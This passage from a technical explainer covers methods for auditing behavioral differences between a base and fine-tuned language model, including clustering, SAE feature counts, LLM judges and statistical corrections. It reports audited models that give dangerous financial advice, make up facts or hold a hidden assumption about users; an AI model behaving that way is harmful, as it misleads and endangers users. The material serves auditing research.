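Each step loses some information. PCA keeps what varies most across the whole collection, so it may drop a distinction that matters for only a few entries. UMAP preserves neighborhoods better than distances between separate groups, and it normally involves some randomness, so entries on the border between two groups may move from one run to the next. The 23 entries in the example are far too few for a reduction to 128 numbers to make sense, so we assume they stay as they were.

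The method then groups the entries with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for regions where points lie close together. *Exploring the Feasibility of Employing a Hybrid Machine Learning Method* (2025), which used HDBSCAN on student physics essays, describes its main steps. The algorithm first connects all points in a tree of short links, then removes the links one by one and records which points are still connected. This produces a hierarchy of large groups that split into smaller ones, from which HDBSCAN selects the most stable.

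The user sets the minimum group size, not the number of groups. *Curiosity-driven search for novel non-equilibrium behaviors* (2022), a physics study of coupled oscillators, used different minimums for two systems. For one, the researchers wanted only coarse features, so they required at least 100 of 1,600 samples per group and obtained three groups. For the other, they wanted finer distinctions, so they lowered the minimum to 20 and obtained five. A lower minimum allows smaller groups to form, but the systems also differed, so it may not account for the whole increase.

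HDBSCAN also labels some points as noise instead of assigning them to a group. *Beyond Labeling* (2019), which used the algorithm to sort the network behavior of malware, treats this as a strength because forcing every point into a group would make the groups less coherent. It also cautions that discarding too many points can be counterproductive. In a behavioral diff, the discarded points may include the most serious behavior. With a minimum group size of three, or even two, the single entry about bleach becomes noise, and the auditor never sees a hypothesis about it.

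The method is weakest here for a rare but dangerous difference, because the algorithm considers only how many similar entries there are, even if the extracting model described the danger well. An auditor can recover some of these differences by having a language model read the entries labeled as noise and flag any behavior that would be serious even if it happened only once. This takes much less work than reading 1,000 response pairs. The flagged entries are only leads, so the auditor would have to write new prompts about household chemicals to find out whether the tuned model gives such advice regularly.

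### Summarizing a group as one hypothesis

Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads the descriptions in each group and writes one hypothesis that covers their shared theme. The prompt calls for a short, testable statement, such as "Provides short and concise answers". Gemini does not read the original answers, so any error in the descriptions carries over to the hypothesis.

A summary can easily go beyond its evidence. Suppose four of the five entries about apologies mention only an apology, while the fifth adds that the tuned model accepted a user's false claim. If the summary is "apologizes to users and accepts what they say, even when it is wrong", only one pair supports the second half, which is the half that would worry an auditor.

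Later checks may not catch this. The judge that Kempf and colleagues used favors the answer that meets more of the criteria in a hypothesis, so an answer that contains only an apology could count in favor of the whole statement. Their real results include summaries with unproven additions. For example, the hypothesis about tables in the newer Gemini preview adds that the tables are there "for enhanced readability, comparison, and clarity". A count of tables confirms the first part of the hypothesis but doesn't test the stated purpose.

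The early work of Zhong and colleagues suggests two ways to keep summaries narrow. The first is to end each proposal at the first comma or full stop, as they did, which limits each hypothesis to one claim. The second is to contrast a group with material outside it, because a model that reads only the group can find what its members share but cannot tell whether other groups share it too. Zhong and colleagues used their system to describe groups of sentences by comparing each group with all the others. On ten groups, its descriptions had an average classification accuracy of 0.80, against 0.77 for descriptions by a human expert.

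### Deciding which model shows the behavior more

The method then goes back to the record of which model each entry named and sets the direction by majority. If the majority model has less than 65% of the entries in a group, the method discards the group. In the invented example, this produces the following results:

| Group | Entries | Share naming the tuned model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 | 80% | Hypothesis: the tuned model gives shorter answers |
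| Apologies | 5 | 100% | Hypothesis: the tuned model apologizes and accepts false claims |
| Sending the user elsewhere | 7 | 57% | Discarded |
| Bleach | 1 | 100% | No group, so no hypothesis |

*The invented example after grouping, summarizing and assigning directions.*

The rule can hide a real change, as it does in the group about sending the user elsewhere. The tuned model has stopped telling people to see a doctor or lawyer, and it has started sending them to customer service when they ask about something unrelated to the shop. Each change is consistent, with the first appearing in all three of its pairs and the second in all four. After the merge, they look like a single behavior that both models show about equally often, so the rule removes it as noise. With six entries about customer service instead of four, the share would have been 67% and the rule would have kept the group, but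 the hypothesis would not have mentioned doctors.

The opposite descriptions of length would cause a similar problem. If two of the eight entries that support brevity were worded as "the base model is more detailed," the share naming the tuned model would fall from 80% to 60%, and the method would discard the most common difference in the example. This does not always happen, since the length difference survived in the real Qwen audit, but a discarded group is still worth checking before concluding that it contains nothing.

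The 65% rule removes many groups in which the two models do not differ. In small groups, however, a majority this large can easily arise by chance, which is one reason to run a null comparison. Hypotheses that survive the rule must also pass a judge's checks, first against the response pairs they came from and then against held-out prompts.

### Summarizing without clusters, or grouping the prompts first

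Like clustering, a stricter test for what counts as a difference can shorten a long list. Jiang and colleagues built a language-model baseline that compares one model's answer with several other models' answers to the same prompt. It records a property as a difference only if the first model's answer is the only one that has it or the only one that lacks it. This is stricter than comparing two single answers, because a property that even one other model shares does not count. An auditor could apply the same rule to several answers from one base model, which would remove some differences that come only from random sampling.

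Their baseline then either clusters the differences or summarizes them directly. In the direct route, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarizes the list in batches, because the whole list may be too long to read at once, and then combines the summaries into at most ten hypotheses. This route doesn't label isolated entries as noise, so the entry about bleach could reach the final hypotheses. But a language model that condenses thousands of differences into so few hypotheses will tend to keep the most common ones. The clustering route may also drop entries when it names the clusters, because the naming prompt contains only representative differences from each one.

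Pope and colleagues group the prompts instead of the differences, and a model writes one hypothesis for each group, typically after reading 20 response pairs. They criticize VibeCheck for not controlling for the subjects of the answers when it looks for differences, which makes it hard to tell the effect of a change in the model from the effect of a change in context. In their design, the pairs in a group come from related prompts, so differences between subjects influence the hypothesis less.

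Grouping related prompts helps reveal behavior that depends on the subject. A general sample of prompts might contain one question about cleaning products, but a group of related prompts could contain 20. If the tuned model gave dangerous advice in most of its answers, the proposing model would almost certainly notice it. If the advice were rare, however, the group's only hypothesis would probably describe a more common difference, such as length. Common differences can therefore hide rare ones as easily in a group as in a cluster.

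Pope and colleagues also merge overlapping hypotheses differently. A language model scores how well each answer in a shared set matches each hypothesis, and the method groups hypotheses whose scores rise and fall together. Hypotheses that sound alike can therefore stay separate. In the invented example, a hypothesis about doctors and one about customer service would fit different answers, so the method would not group them. The grouping happens only after each hypothesis has passed a check, and it cannot separate behaviors that an earlier summary has merged.

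Their experiments with role-playing instructions show how well a vague hypothesis can perform. They knew which trait they had given the model, so a language model could label whether each hypothesis named that trait. They used AUC to measure how well each hypothesis separated the two models. AUC is the probability that a random answer from one model scores higher than a random answer from the other, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

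Hypotheses that named the trait had an average AUC of 0.96 on new prompts from the same group and 0.92 on prompts from other groups. Those that did not name it typically described related but less specific traits, and they averaged 0.90 and 0.82. These hypotheses still separated the models well, so an auditor who did not already know the trait could not rely on a high AUC to show that a hypothesis described the change correctly.

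## Counting text features instead, and how the two approaches compare

In the pipelines described so far, a language model reads answers and lists the differences it finds. Jiang and colleagues start from a fixed list of tens of thousands of text properties. They count how many answers from each model have each property, and then a language model describes the properties whose counts differ most. The counts don't depend on a language model finding the differences, but the method can't find a property that is missing from the list.

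### A list of properties from a sparse autoencoder

The list comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a language model. For each token it reads, the language model computes a vector of activations *x*, whose individual numbers have no obvious meaning. The SAE turns *x* into a longer vector *a* and then rebuilds *x* from it:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

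x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights W and b to bring x̂ close to *x*, while a penalty keeps most entries of *a* at zero. Because only a few entries can be active on any token, each one tends to respond to a single recognizable concept, such as dogs. Researchers call these entries features. To name a feature, a language model compares ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't.

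Interpretability researchers usually train an SAE on the model they want to understand. Jiang and colleagues instead use a separate reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, to process the answers of both audited models, so an auditor still needs only those answers.

The interpretability company Goodfire trained the SAE on a million chat conversations. It has 65,536 features, of which 61,521 have descriptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features. That would be a drawback in a safety audit, since those features might be the ones that respond to dangerous advice. The method recovered known differences between texts notably less well with SAEs for a much smaller reader model, Gemma 2 2B, and an SAE with 16,000 features did worse than one with 65,000.

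### From counts to hypotheses

The method turns two sets of answers into hypotheses as follows.

1. The reader model processes every answer, and the SAE computes the activation of each feature on each token.
2. For each answer, the method keeps only the highest activation of each feature. A feature counts as present if it is active on at least one token.
3. The method subtracts the share of one model's answers that contain the feature from the share of the other's. A feature present in 30% of the tuned model's answers and 10% of the base model's has a difference of 20 percentage points.
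4. It keeps up to 200 features with the largest differences, provided that they exceed 3 points.
5. A language model relabels each of these features after reading ten answers that activate it, with the active tokens marked, and ten that don't.
6. A language model merges overlapping descriptions into at most ten hypotheses.

In the invented furniture shop example, this approach would avoid one of the mistakes that clustering made. Advice to see a doctor and advice to contact customer service would probably activate different features. The counts would then be 0 against 3 answers for one and 4 against 0 for the other, so both changes would survive. The bleach answer would still be missed, because one answer among 1,000 is a difference of 0.1 points, far below the 3-point cut-off.

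Answer length is a harder case. The method records whether a feature is present but not how often it is active, and a shorter answer has fewer tokens on which any feature could appear. If the tuned model wrote shorter answers, the auditor might see a long list of things the base model does more, such as adding headings and caveats, but no single statement that covers them all.

A separate test by Jiang and colleagues supports this concern. They used features to search chat answers for a given property and scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 when every matching answer comes first. For answers stuck in a repetitive loop, features scored 0.53 and ordinary embeddings scored 0.13. For brief answers, features scored 0.43 and embeddings scored 0.66. The feature whose label best matched "brief" concerned instructions that ask for brevity, not answers that are brief.

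### Reading the prompt along with the answer

Jiang and colleagues gave the reader model only the answers. When Kempf and colleagues adapted the method, they included the prompts too, because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. For example, "Yes, you should do it" is friendly advice if the user asked whether to help a friend, but dangerous if the user asked whether to hurt one. A language model's activations on each token reflect the text before that token, so a reader that has seen the prompt can represent the two answers differently.

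They still count features only on the answer's tokens. If they also counted the prompt, a question about investing could activate a finance feature for both models, and the feature would show no difference even if only one answer discussed finance.

To make the comparison fairer, they also had the feature method produce 40 hypotheses instead of 10, closer to the number from their language-model pipeline, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite them in a consistent style so that phrasing would not affect the evaluation.

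### What each method found in the risky-advice model

Kempf and colleagues ran both methods on the Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The table gives three hypotheses from each method, with scores on the held-out prompts. The last two columns are ratings from 1 to 5 by other language models.

| Method | Hypothesis about the tuned model | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
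|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Language model | Makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% | 3.33 | 5.0 |
| Features | Gives counterintuitive or harmful advice, often oversimplified or overconfident | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 | 5.0 |
| Features | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful acts | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |
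| Features | Uses more pronouns that refer back, and promotes aggressive growth strategies | 82.4% | 3.4% | 3.67 | 4.0 |

*Example hypotheses, shortened, from Kempf and colleagues.*

Both methods found the harmful advice, but the feature-based hypothesis has a frequency five times as high. Its wording also covers advice that is merely overconfident or against common practice, so the judge could apply it to many more answers. Because frequency depends on how a hypothesis is worded, an auditor can't use it to conclude that one method found more harm than the other.

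The last hypothesis in the table combines two unrelated traits, a grammatical habit and a preference for risk. An answer could easily have one without the other, so the hypothesis's accuracy doesn't show which trait the judge relied on.

Only the language-model method reported the drop in average answer length, from 495.8 to 68.1 tokens. Features can reveal a change in length if something in the text marks it. For the Gemma model trained to assume a female user, one feature hypothesis linked shorter answers to the end-of-text marker. That hypothesis had a frequency of 32.7%, compared with 83.0% for the language-model method's direct statement about length.

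The language-model method was also the only one to report made-up facts, but the evidence for this finding is weaker. The judge was instructed not to use outside knowledge, so it could look only for details that the prompt and the answers did not support. Its accuracy of 71.3% shows that it found more such details in the tuned model's answers. The researchers did not count false statements as they counted tokens.

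Jiang and colleagues' comparison of LLaVA-Next with Vicuna-7B makes the finding more plausible. According to their language-model baseline, LLaVA-Next reasoned badly 5.3 percentage points more often and made factual errors 2.3 points more often. The feature hypotheses for the same pair concerned sarcasm, disclaimers and corrupted characters, and none mentioned correctness. In both experiments, a language model that read the answers found factual errors that the features did not reveal.

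### Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

The researchers knew what the fine-tuning data contained in the Qwen test, but not when they compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Both methods reported the increase in tables, from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers by direct count. The language-model hypothesis described organized, structured information, while the feature hypothesis named the vertical bars and hyphens that produce a table.

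The feature method also found more mathematical notation in the preview. The language-model method captured this only indirectly, through hypotheses that the stable version lacked advanced formatting. Kempf and colleagues found equations written in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, in 5.2% of the stable version's answers and 11.1% of the preview's. Features are well suited to detecting this kind of formatting change because specific symbols mark it in the text.

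The judge found the table behavior in 11.4% of held-out pairs, close to the increase in the direct count. Kempf and colleagues take this as a sign that frequency reflects real rates. That is reasonable for tables, which are easy to recognize, but the match is weaker evidence for harmful advice or hidden assumptions, where the same judge has given inconsistent verdicts.

Hypotheses were also less reliable here than for the fine-tuned models. Average accuracy was above 87% for both methods on Qwen and Gemma, but on the two Gemini releases it fell to 63.4% for the language-model method and 72.3% for the feature method. A hypothesis with 50% accuracy gives no information about which model shows the behavior more. The paper's main text describes the methods as closely matched on accuracy, but a nine-point gap is considerable when both scores are this close to 50%. The two Gemini releases are also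 the most similar pair of models compared.

### Abstraction, interest and acceptance

Kempf and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 rate every hypothesis from 1 to 5 for abstraction and for interest, and averaged the three scores. The models read one hypothesis at a time, without the answers behind it, and had to assume it was true. On the abstraction scale, 1 means a pattern in single words or symbols and 5 means a broad tendency in behavior. The interest scale measures how valuable the difference would be to a practitioner.

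The two methods differed most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses were. The language-model method's abstraction scores averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 across the three experiments, and the feature method's between 2.4 and 3.5. For the hypotheses about tables, the scores were 3.0 and 1.33, respectively. A low score isn't a fault in itself, since anyone can test a claim about vertical bars by counting them, but it takes a further step to see that users are getting more tables.

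Neither method consistently produced more interesting hypotheses. Average interest ratings ranged from 1.8 to 2.7, and the largest gap was on Qwen, where text features scored 2.71 and the language-model method 2.24. But the individual ratings are hard to defend. The plain hypothesis that the tuned model gives dangerous advice scored 2.67, while an odd one about connecting words in harmful sentences scored 4.33. The raters were instructed to penalize vague hypotheses and reward novel and specific ones, so they may have given more weight to an unusual detail than to the danger. An auditor who sorted hypotheses by interest would see the one about connecting words before the one about dangerous advice.

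The abstraction ratings have a similar problem. The instructions assign word choice a 1 or 2, even if it hints at something broader, but the hypothesis about connecting words scored 3.33. Kempf and colleagues advise against reading much into absolute scores but consider relative rankings informative. That seems right for the average gap in abstraction, which appears in all three experiments, but less so for the ranking of individual hypotheses.

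The third comparison is the acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge accepts on the same answers that produced them. It was usually higher for the language-model method, and much higher on Gemma. One likely reason is that only the counting step of the feature method is exact. A feature may be more common in one model's answers, but if its new label is wrong, the judge will reject the hypothesis.

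All these scores come from language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged accuracy, frequency and acceptance. It also listed the differences for one method, relabeled the features for the other and summarized the results of both, so a weakness in that model could affect every part of the comparison. Direct measurement supports only the findings on answer length, tables and equations. The scores cover only the hypotheses the methods produced, so they can't show which real differences both methods missed.

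### Why the two papers reach different verdicts

Two studies comparing these approaches had more similar results than their conclusions suggest. Jiang and colleagues concluded that counting features reveals bigger differences than using a language model to find them, at a half to an eighth of the cost. Kempf and colleagues found the two approaches about equal.

In a first test, Jiang and colleagues compared texts with a known difference, such as film descriptions of different genres or answers written in different tones. GPT-5 graded each method's description of the difference, giving 1 if it meant the same as the known difference and 0.5 if it was related. Counting features averaged 0.75 on films and 0.80 on tones, while asking GPT-5 directly for the main difference averaged 0.90 and 0.78. Counting features therefore had no clear advantage in finding a single prominent difference.

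Features did better than the baselines mainly when the researchers compared one model with nine others at once. More of the feature hypotheses then passed the judge's check, and together they applied to more of the model's answers. Using features, the researchers found, for example, that Grok-4 offered further help 46 percentage points more often than any of the others, but a language-model baseline that clustered the differences found nearly the same trait with the same gap. When they compared only two models or two system prompts, features passed the check about as often as the baselines and covered similar or slightly fewer answers. All three experiments by Kempf and colleagues compared two models, so the two papers' results largely agree in the setting that both tested.

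In the two-model comparisons of Jiang and colleagues, feature hypotheses still had larger average differences than those from the summarizing baseline, but this is partly due to a few hypotheses. For LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B, the four feature hypotheses that passed had an average difference of about 5.9 points, compared with about 3.7 for the six from the baseline. One feature hypothesis, that LLaVA-Next more often appeals to common knowledge, had a difference of 15.9 points, and the other three averaged 2.6. That hypothesis is probably a misleading description of the stray "everybody" and "nobody" that LLaVA-Next inserts into its answers. The cut-off for passing was also only 1 point, a difference that chance could produce in a sample of 1,000 prompts.

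The baselines differed too. Jiang and colleagues used k-means, an algorithm that puts every item into one of a preset number of groups. With ten groups, unrelated differences were combined into one hypothesis. One hypothesis for LLaVA-Next was that its answers are either more complete or much less helpful, which almost any answer could satisfy. The pipeline of Kempf and colleagues doesn't force differences together, so it was a stronger baseline.

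The judges may explain more of the gap. The judge in the earlier paper read one answer at a time, without the prompt or the other model's answer, and replied yes or no to each hypothesis, defaulting to no when unsure. Such a judge can easily recognize a table or a closing offer of help, but it can't compare lengths. Kempf and colleagues' judge saw the prompt and both answers, which suits the comparative hypotheses that language models tend to propose. Generating 40 hypotheses from features instead of 10 probably also brought in weaker ones.

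### Cost and reuse

The token savings from features also grow with the number of models an auditor compares. For LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B, Jiang and colleagues used 0.7 million tokens with features and 1.3 to 1.7 million with their two baselines. In the comparisons with nine other models, they used 3.5 million with features and 25 to 28 million with the baselines. The reader model processes each answer once, and the stored features can be reused in any number of comparisons, whereas a language model must reread the answers each time. These totals weight Llama and Gemini tokens equally, so they are only a rough guide to price.

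This makes features attractive for tracking a model over time, for instance across the checkpoints of a fine-tuning run. Jiang and colleagues did something similar with five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They kept the features that became more common with each new model and found, among other things, that models from GPT-4.1 onward offer personalized follow-ups. For a single comparison between a tuned model and its base, the token savings are small. Kempf and colleagues recommend language models for changes in tone or length, and features for changes in specific words or formatting.

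Stored features can also connect answers to the prompts that triggered them, which a comparison of averages can't do. Jiang and colleagues examined 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open chat model, from Llama-3.1-8B. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to appear with a feature for hope in the answers. The examples with this pattern were mathematics problems whose answers included "I hope it is correct". The study's language-model baseline missed the connection.

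They then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned the phrase, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never used it. It appeared mostly in problems that had several parts and involved a character, including some coding problems.

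## Checking a stated difference on unseen prompts

Jiang and colleagues could test what Tulu 3 had learned by searching new answers for a fixed phrase, but few hypotheses are that easy to test. No text search can find every answer that is "unethical, dangerous, or harmful", for example. Kempf and colleagues therefore have their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check each hypothesis twice, first on the pairs that produced it and then on the 500 held-out prompts. They remove a hypothesis if the verdicts from the first check contradict its direction.

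The second check is necessary because chance differences can easily turn into hypotheses. Suppose the two models show a trait equally, and five extracted differences concern that trait. Each difference is equally likely to name either model, so there is a 37.5% chance that at least four of the five name the same one, which is enough to pass the 65% rule. A judge that reread the same pairs would probably find the same lopsided split and confirm the hypothesis, but on new prompts the split would be close to even. The Google DeepMind team expects a similar benefit for its auditing agents if one run proposes the hypotheses and a separate run tests them.

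### How the judge reaches a verdict

For each held-out prompt, the judge receives the prompt, the two answers under the labels 1 and 2, and up to ten hypotheses. It replies 1, 2 or "N/A" (neither) to each hypothesis. It isn't told which model wrote which answer, or which model each hypothesis is supposed to describe, so it can't just agree with the prediction. A program converts each reply into a verdict J, which is 1 if the judge picked the predicted model, −1 if it picked the other one, and 0 if it picked neither.

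The judge knows the hypothesis only from its wording, so the wording must be complete. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a prompt instructing an automated auditor to describe both the kind of query and the expected response in every hypothesis, and to leave out internal labels and round numbers.

If both answers partly fit a hypothesis, the judge must work through a list of tie-breakers, such as which answer shows the behavior more explicitly, before it may answer "neither". It will therefore pick a winner in many pairs that a person would call a tie. The verdict is 0 when neither answer fits, and also when both fit equally well after the tie-breakers, so a behavior that both models show equally in every answer would have a frequency of zero.

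The judge also has to prefer evidence from the whole answer over "small artifacts", which could lead it to overlook an oddity like LLaVA-Next's stray "nobody". A judge that strictly followed the rule against outside knowledge might not recognize the bleach advice in the furniture shop example as dangerous. That rule may also have lowered the measured frequency of harmful advice in the Qwen audit, which was 3.4%.

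### Which answer comes first

Language models often favor an answer because of its position. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two judges on 29 questions. On 21 of them, GPT-4o-mini, which is also one of VibeCheck's two judges, preferred the first answer in most of its verdicts. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is not significantly different from an even split. Position bias depends on the judge model as well as the procedure.

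*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often a judge's verdict on a pair of answers does not reverse when the answers swap places. Over 1,120 pairs, the rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller relative of the judge that Kempf and colleagues used, and 76.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Verdicts may be more consistent in an audit, because a specific hypothesis gives the judge a narrower question than a general comparison.

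Kempf and colleagues swap the order of the two answers at random in half of the cases and undo the swap afterwards, so that position bias favors neither model on average. In VibeCheck, Dunlap and colleagues have every pair judged in both orders and count it as a tie if the two verdicts disagree.

The two designs can give quite different scores for the same behavior. Suppose that in 100 of 500 pairs the judge recognizes the behavior in the predicted model's answer, in another 100 it picks whichever answer comes first, and in the remaining 300 it picks neither.

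| Design | Predicted model | Other model | Neither | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, random order | 150 | 50 | 300 | 40% | 75% |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as a tie | 100 | 0 | 400 | 20% | 100% |

*An invented example, showing the expected number of pairs.*

Judging each pair in both orders gives cleaner numbers than judging it once in a random order, but takes twice as many calls to the judge. With a judge as inconsistent as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it would also turn most pairs into ties. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a random order is enough if the aim is only to improve a judge's correlation with a reference, but other biases remain once position bias is gone.

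It also ranked several answers to each prompt, first with the answers in a fixed order and then with balanced orders. The top answer changed on 15–41% of prompts, and even the judge with the least average bias changed its choice on at least 21%. An auditor can therefore trust totals over hundreds of pairs more than the judge's verdict on any one pair.

The order of the hypotheses may matter too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that reordering the scoring criteria changed the rankings considerably. Kempf and colleagues put up to ten hypotheses in each call, and they describe swapping the answers but not reordering the hypotheses. An auditor could shuffle the hypotheses without making extra calls.

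### Frequency, accuracy and the score that combines them

For a hypothesis that the judge has checked on *n* pairs, Kempf and colleagues define

frequency: f = (number of pairs where J is 1 or −1) / n

accuracy: acc = (number of pairs where J is 1) / (number of pairs where J is 1 or −1)

Earlier work used a single score. Jiang and colleagues ranked hypotheses by "judge-verified frequency", the difference between the shares of the two models' answers in which a judge found the behavior. With a judge that compares two answers, the equivalent is the share of pairs with a verdict of 1 minus the share with a verdict of −1. These shares are f·acc and f·(1 − acc), so the combined score is

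vfd = f · (2·acc − 1)

VibeCheck's separability score is the same kind of average. A single score makes hypotheses easy to rank, but it combines how often a hypothesis applies with how accurately it picks out the right model. In an example from Kempf and colleagues, a hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. An auditor would probably want to investigate the first, while the second could reflect a slight stylistic tendency or no real difference.

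The two could even describe the same behavior. If a judge recognized a real difference in 10% of pairs and guessed at random in the rest instead of answering "neither", it would pick the predicted model in 10% + 45% = 55% of pairs. Random guesses cancel out in vfd, as in the table above, where both designs score 0.2. This is an advantage of the combined score, because frequency and accuracy both depend on how readily the judge answers "neither". But the guesses add noise, so a given vfd is weaker evidence when frequency is high and accuracy is low.

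The formula gives these scores for four hypotheses from the Qwen audit:

| Hypothesis about the tuned model | Frequency | Accuracy | vfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
| Makes up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
| Gives counterintuitive or harmful advice (from text features) | 17.2% | 96.5% | 0.16 |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.034 |

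*Frequency and accuracy from Kempf and colleagues, with vfd calculated from them.*

The hypothesis that states the safety problem most plainly comes last when sorted by vfd, with about a twentieth of the score for answer length, but would come first if sorted by accuracy. Accuracy alone is a poor guide too, because a hypothesis that the judge applied to only one pair would also reach 100% if that verdict was right. An auditor needs to know how many pairs each accuracy figure is based on and how likely that figure is to occur by chance.

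### Correcting for forty hypotheses

A sign test suits these verdicts. It drops the pairs where the judge answered "neither" and treats each remaining verdict as a coin toss, since the judge would pick each model about equally often if the two did not differ. The p-value is the chance that fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.

The two hypotheses that both score 0.1 on the 500 held-out pairs have very different p-values. The first is right in 50 of 50 pairs (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵), and the second is right in 275 of 500 (p ≈ 0.025). The second would pass the conventional threshold of 0.05 if it were the only hypothesis tested. But if an audit tests 40 hypotheses and all of them are false, on average two will pass that threshold by chance.

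*You've Changed* (2025), which tests many text features to detect whether a provider has changed a model, uses the Bonferroni correction for this problem. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 hypotheses, the threshold becomes 0.00125, so 50 of 50 still passes easily but 275 of 500 fails.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false hypothesis on the list. An auditor who plans to follow up on every finding may accept a few false ones to miss fewer real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those it keeps. Given an acceptable share *q*, it sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* at which the p-value is at most *k*·*q*/*m*, and keeps the first *k* hypotheses. With *q* at 5%, the 275-of-500 hypothesis would pass if about half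 of the 40 hypotheses had p-values at least as small.

Pope and colleagues use this procedure at 5%. Their judge sees one held-out answer at a time, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the hypothesis's description of one model rather than the other. A Mann–Whitney test then checks whether one model's answers tend to score higher than the other's. At 5%, about five of the 108 hypotheses that passed on the Persona prompts for their reasoning-trained model could be false.

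The harmful-advice finding in the Qwen audit rests on only 17 pairs, but the advice came from the tuned model in all 17. The sign test gives a p-value of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the Bonferroni threshold for 40 hypotheses. The small count still makes the estimates imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends down to about 80%, and the interval for frequency runs from about 2% to 5%.

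An even rarer behavior would fail the test however consistent it was. At the corrected threshold, a hypothesis whose pairs all point the same way still needs at least 11 of them, or 2.2% of 500. A behavior in 1% of pairs would appear in about five, and five out of five has a p-value of 0.0625, which fails even without a correction. For a hypothesis this serious, the auditor can write new prompts on the subject and test that hypothesis alone. That test needs no correction if the auditor has settled on the wording and the prompts beforehand.

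### Errors that survive the statistics

A p-value depends on the judge's verdicts, which can be wrong. Kempf and colleagues saw this while investigating why their pipeline had missed the Gemma model's assumption that its user is a woman. Unlike in the usual check, the judge read one answer at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3 Flash both found few answers that assumed a female user, but on English prompts Gemini 2.5 Flash found them more often in the base model, while Gemini 3 Flash found them more often in the tuned model. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave inconsistent verdicts, both on the near-identical advice about modest dress and on advice not to walk alone in the dark, which it sometimes treated as a sign of a female user and sometimes as general advice.

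The reliability of judges varies by trait, as the agreement between VibeCheck's two judges shows. When Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the judges' kappa was 0.64 for the use of bold and italics, 0.53 for comments on ethics and 0.41 for admitting limitations. Of the ten traits shown, the use of personal pronouns had the lowest kappa, at 0.32, although a program can count pronouns exactly. They did count them, and found "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often in Llama's answers. They chose cheap judges to keep costs down and acknowledge that these are often wrong.

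Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because they can confirm a false hypothesis, while random errors mostly make a hypothesis harder to confirm. For example, the tuned Qwen model's answers are so short that they have little room for warnings or qualifications, and a judge might mistake this bluntness for dangerous advice. The judge would make nearly all of these mistakes on the tuned model's answers, so the false hypothesis would reach high accuracy and pass the sign test, and adding more held-out prompts wouldn't expose the error. Here, the model was trained on risky advice, so real harm is the more likely explanation, but in an ordinary audit nobody knows in advance what the training did.

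In their 2023 work on differences between text collections, Zhong and colleagues compared a model's verdicts with human ones. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 71% with human ratings, which they call informative but unreliable. For five findings they describe in detail, the model always estimated a larger difference than human raters did, and in four its estimate was at least twice as large. For example, it estimated that reviews of a low-cost airline complained about legroom 38 percentage points more often than reviews of its parent company, while human raters found a gap of 16 points. Errors in the model's judgments may not explain the whole discrepancy, because its estimates came from the same half of the data that had suggested the findings.

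### What manual checking adds

Simple programs can test whether the two models' answers differ in length or in their use of tables or equations, but not whether users care about those differences. Testing the other hypotheses requires people to read the answers.

Zhong and colleagues paid crowd workers about $1,500 to check 21 findings on fewer than 200 texts each. For each text, three people rated how certain they were that the finding applied. Thirteen findings passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 10%. The researchers had picked these 21 from 3,296 partly because they looked likely to pass, so a smaller share of the full list would probably have passed.

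A human-labeled sample can also correct the judge's figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses people's labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity *q₁* (the share of real cases it detects) and its specificity *q₀* (the share of other cases it correctly rejects). If the judge reports a rate *p*, the corrected rate is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For a rare behavior, the judge's specificity matters most. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags harmful advice in 3.4% of cases, the corrected rate is 1.6%. If its specificity is 96.6%, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for the 3.4%.

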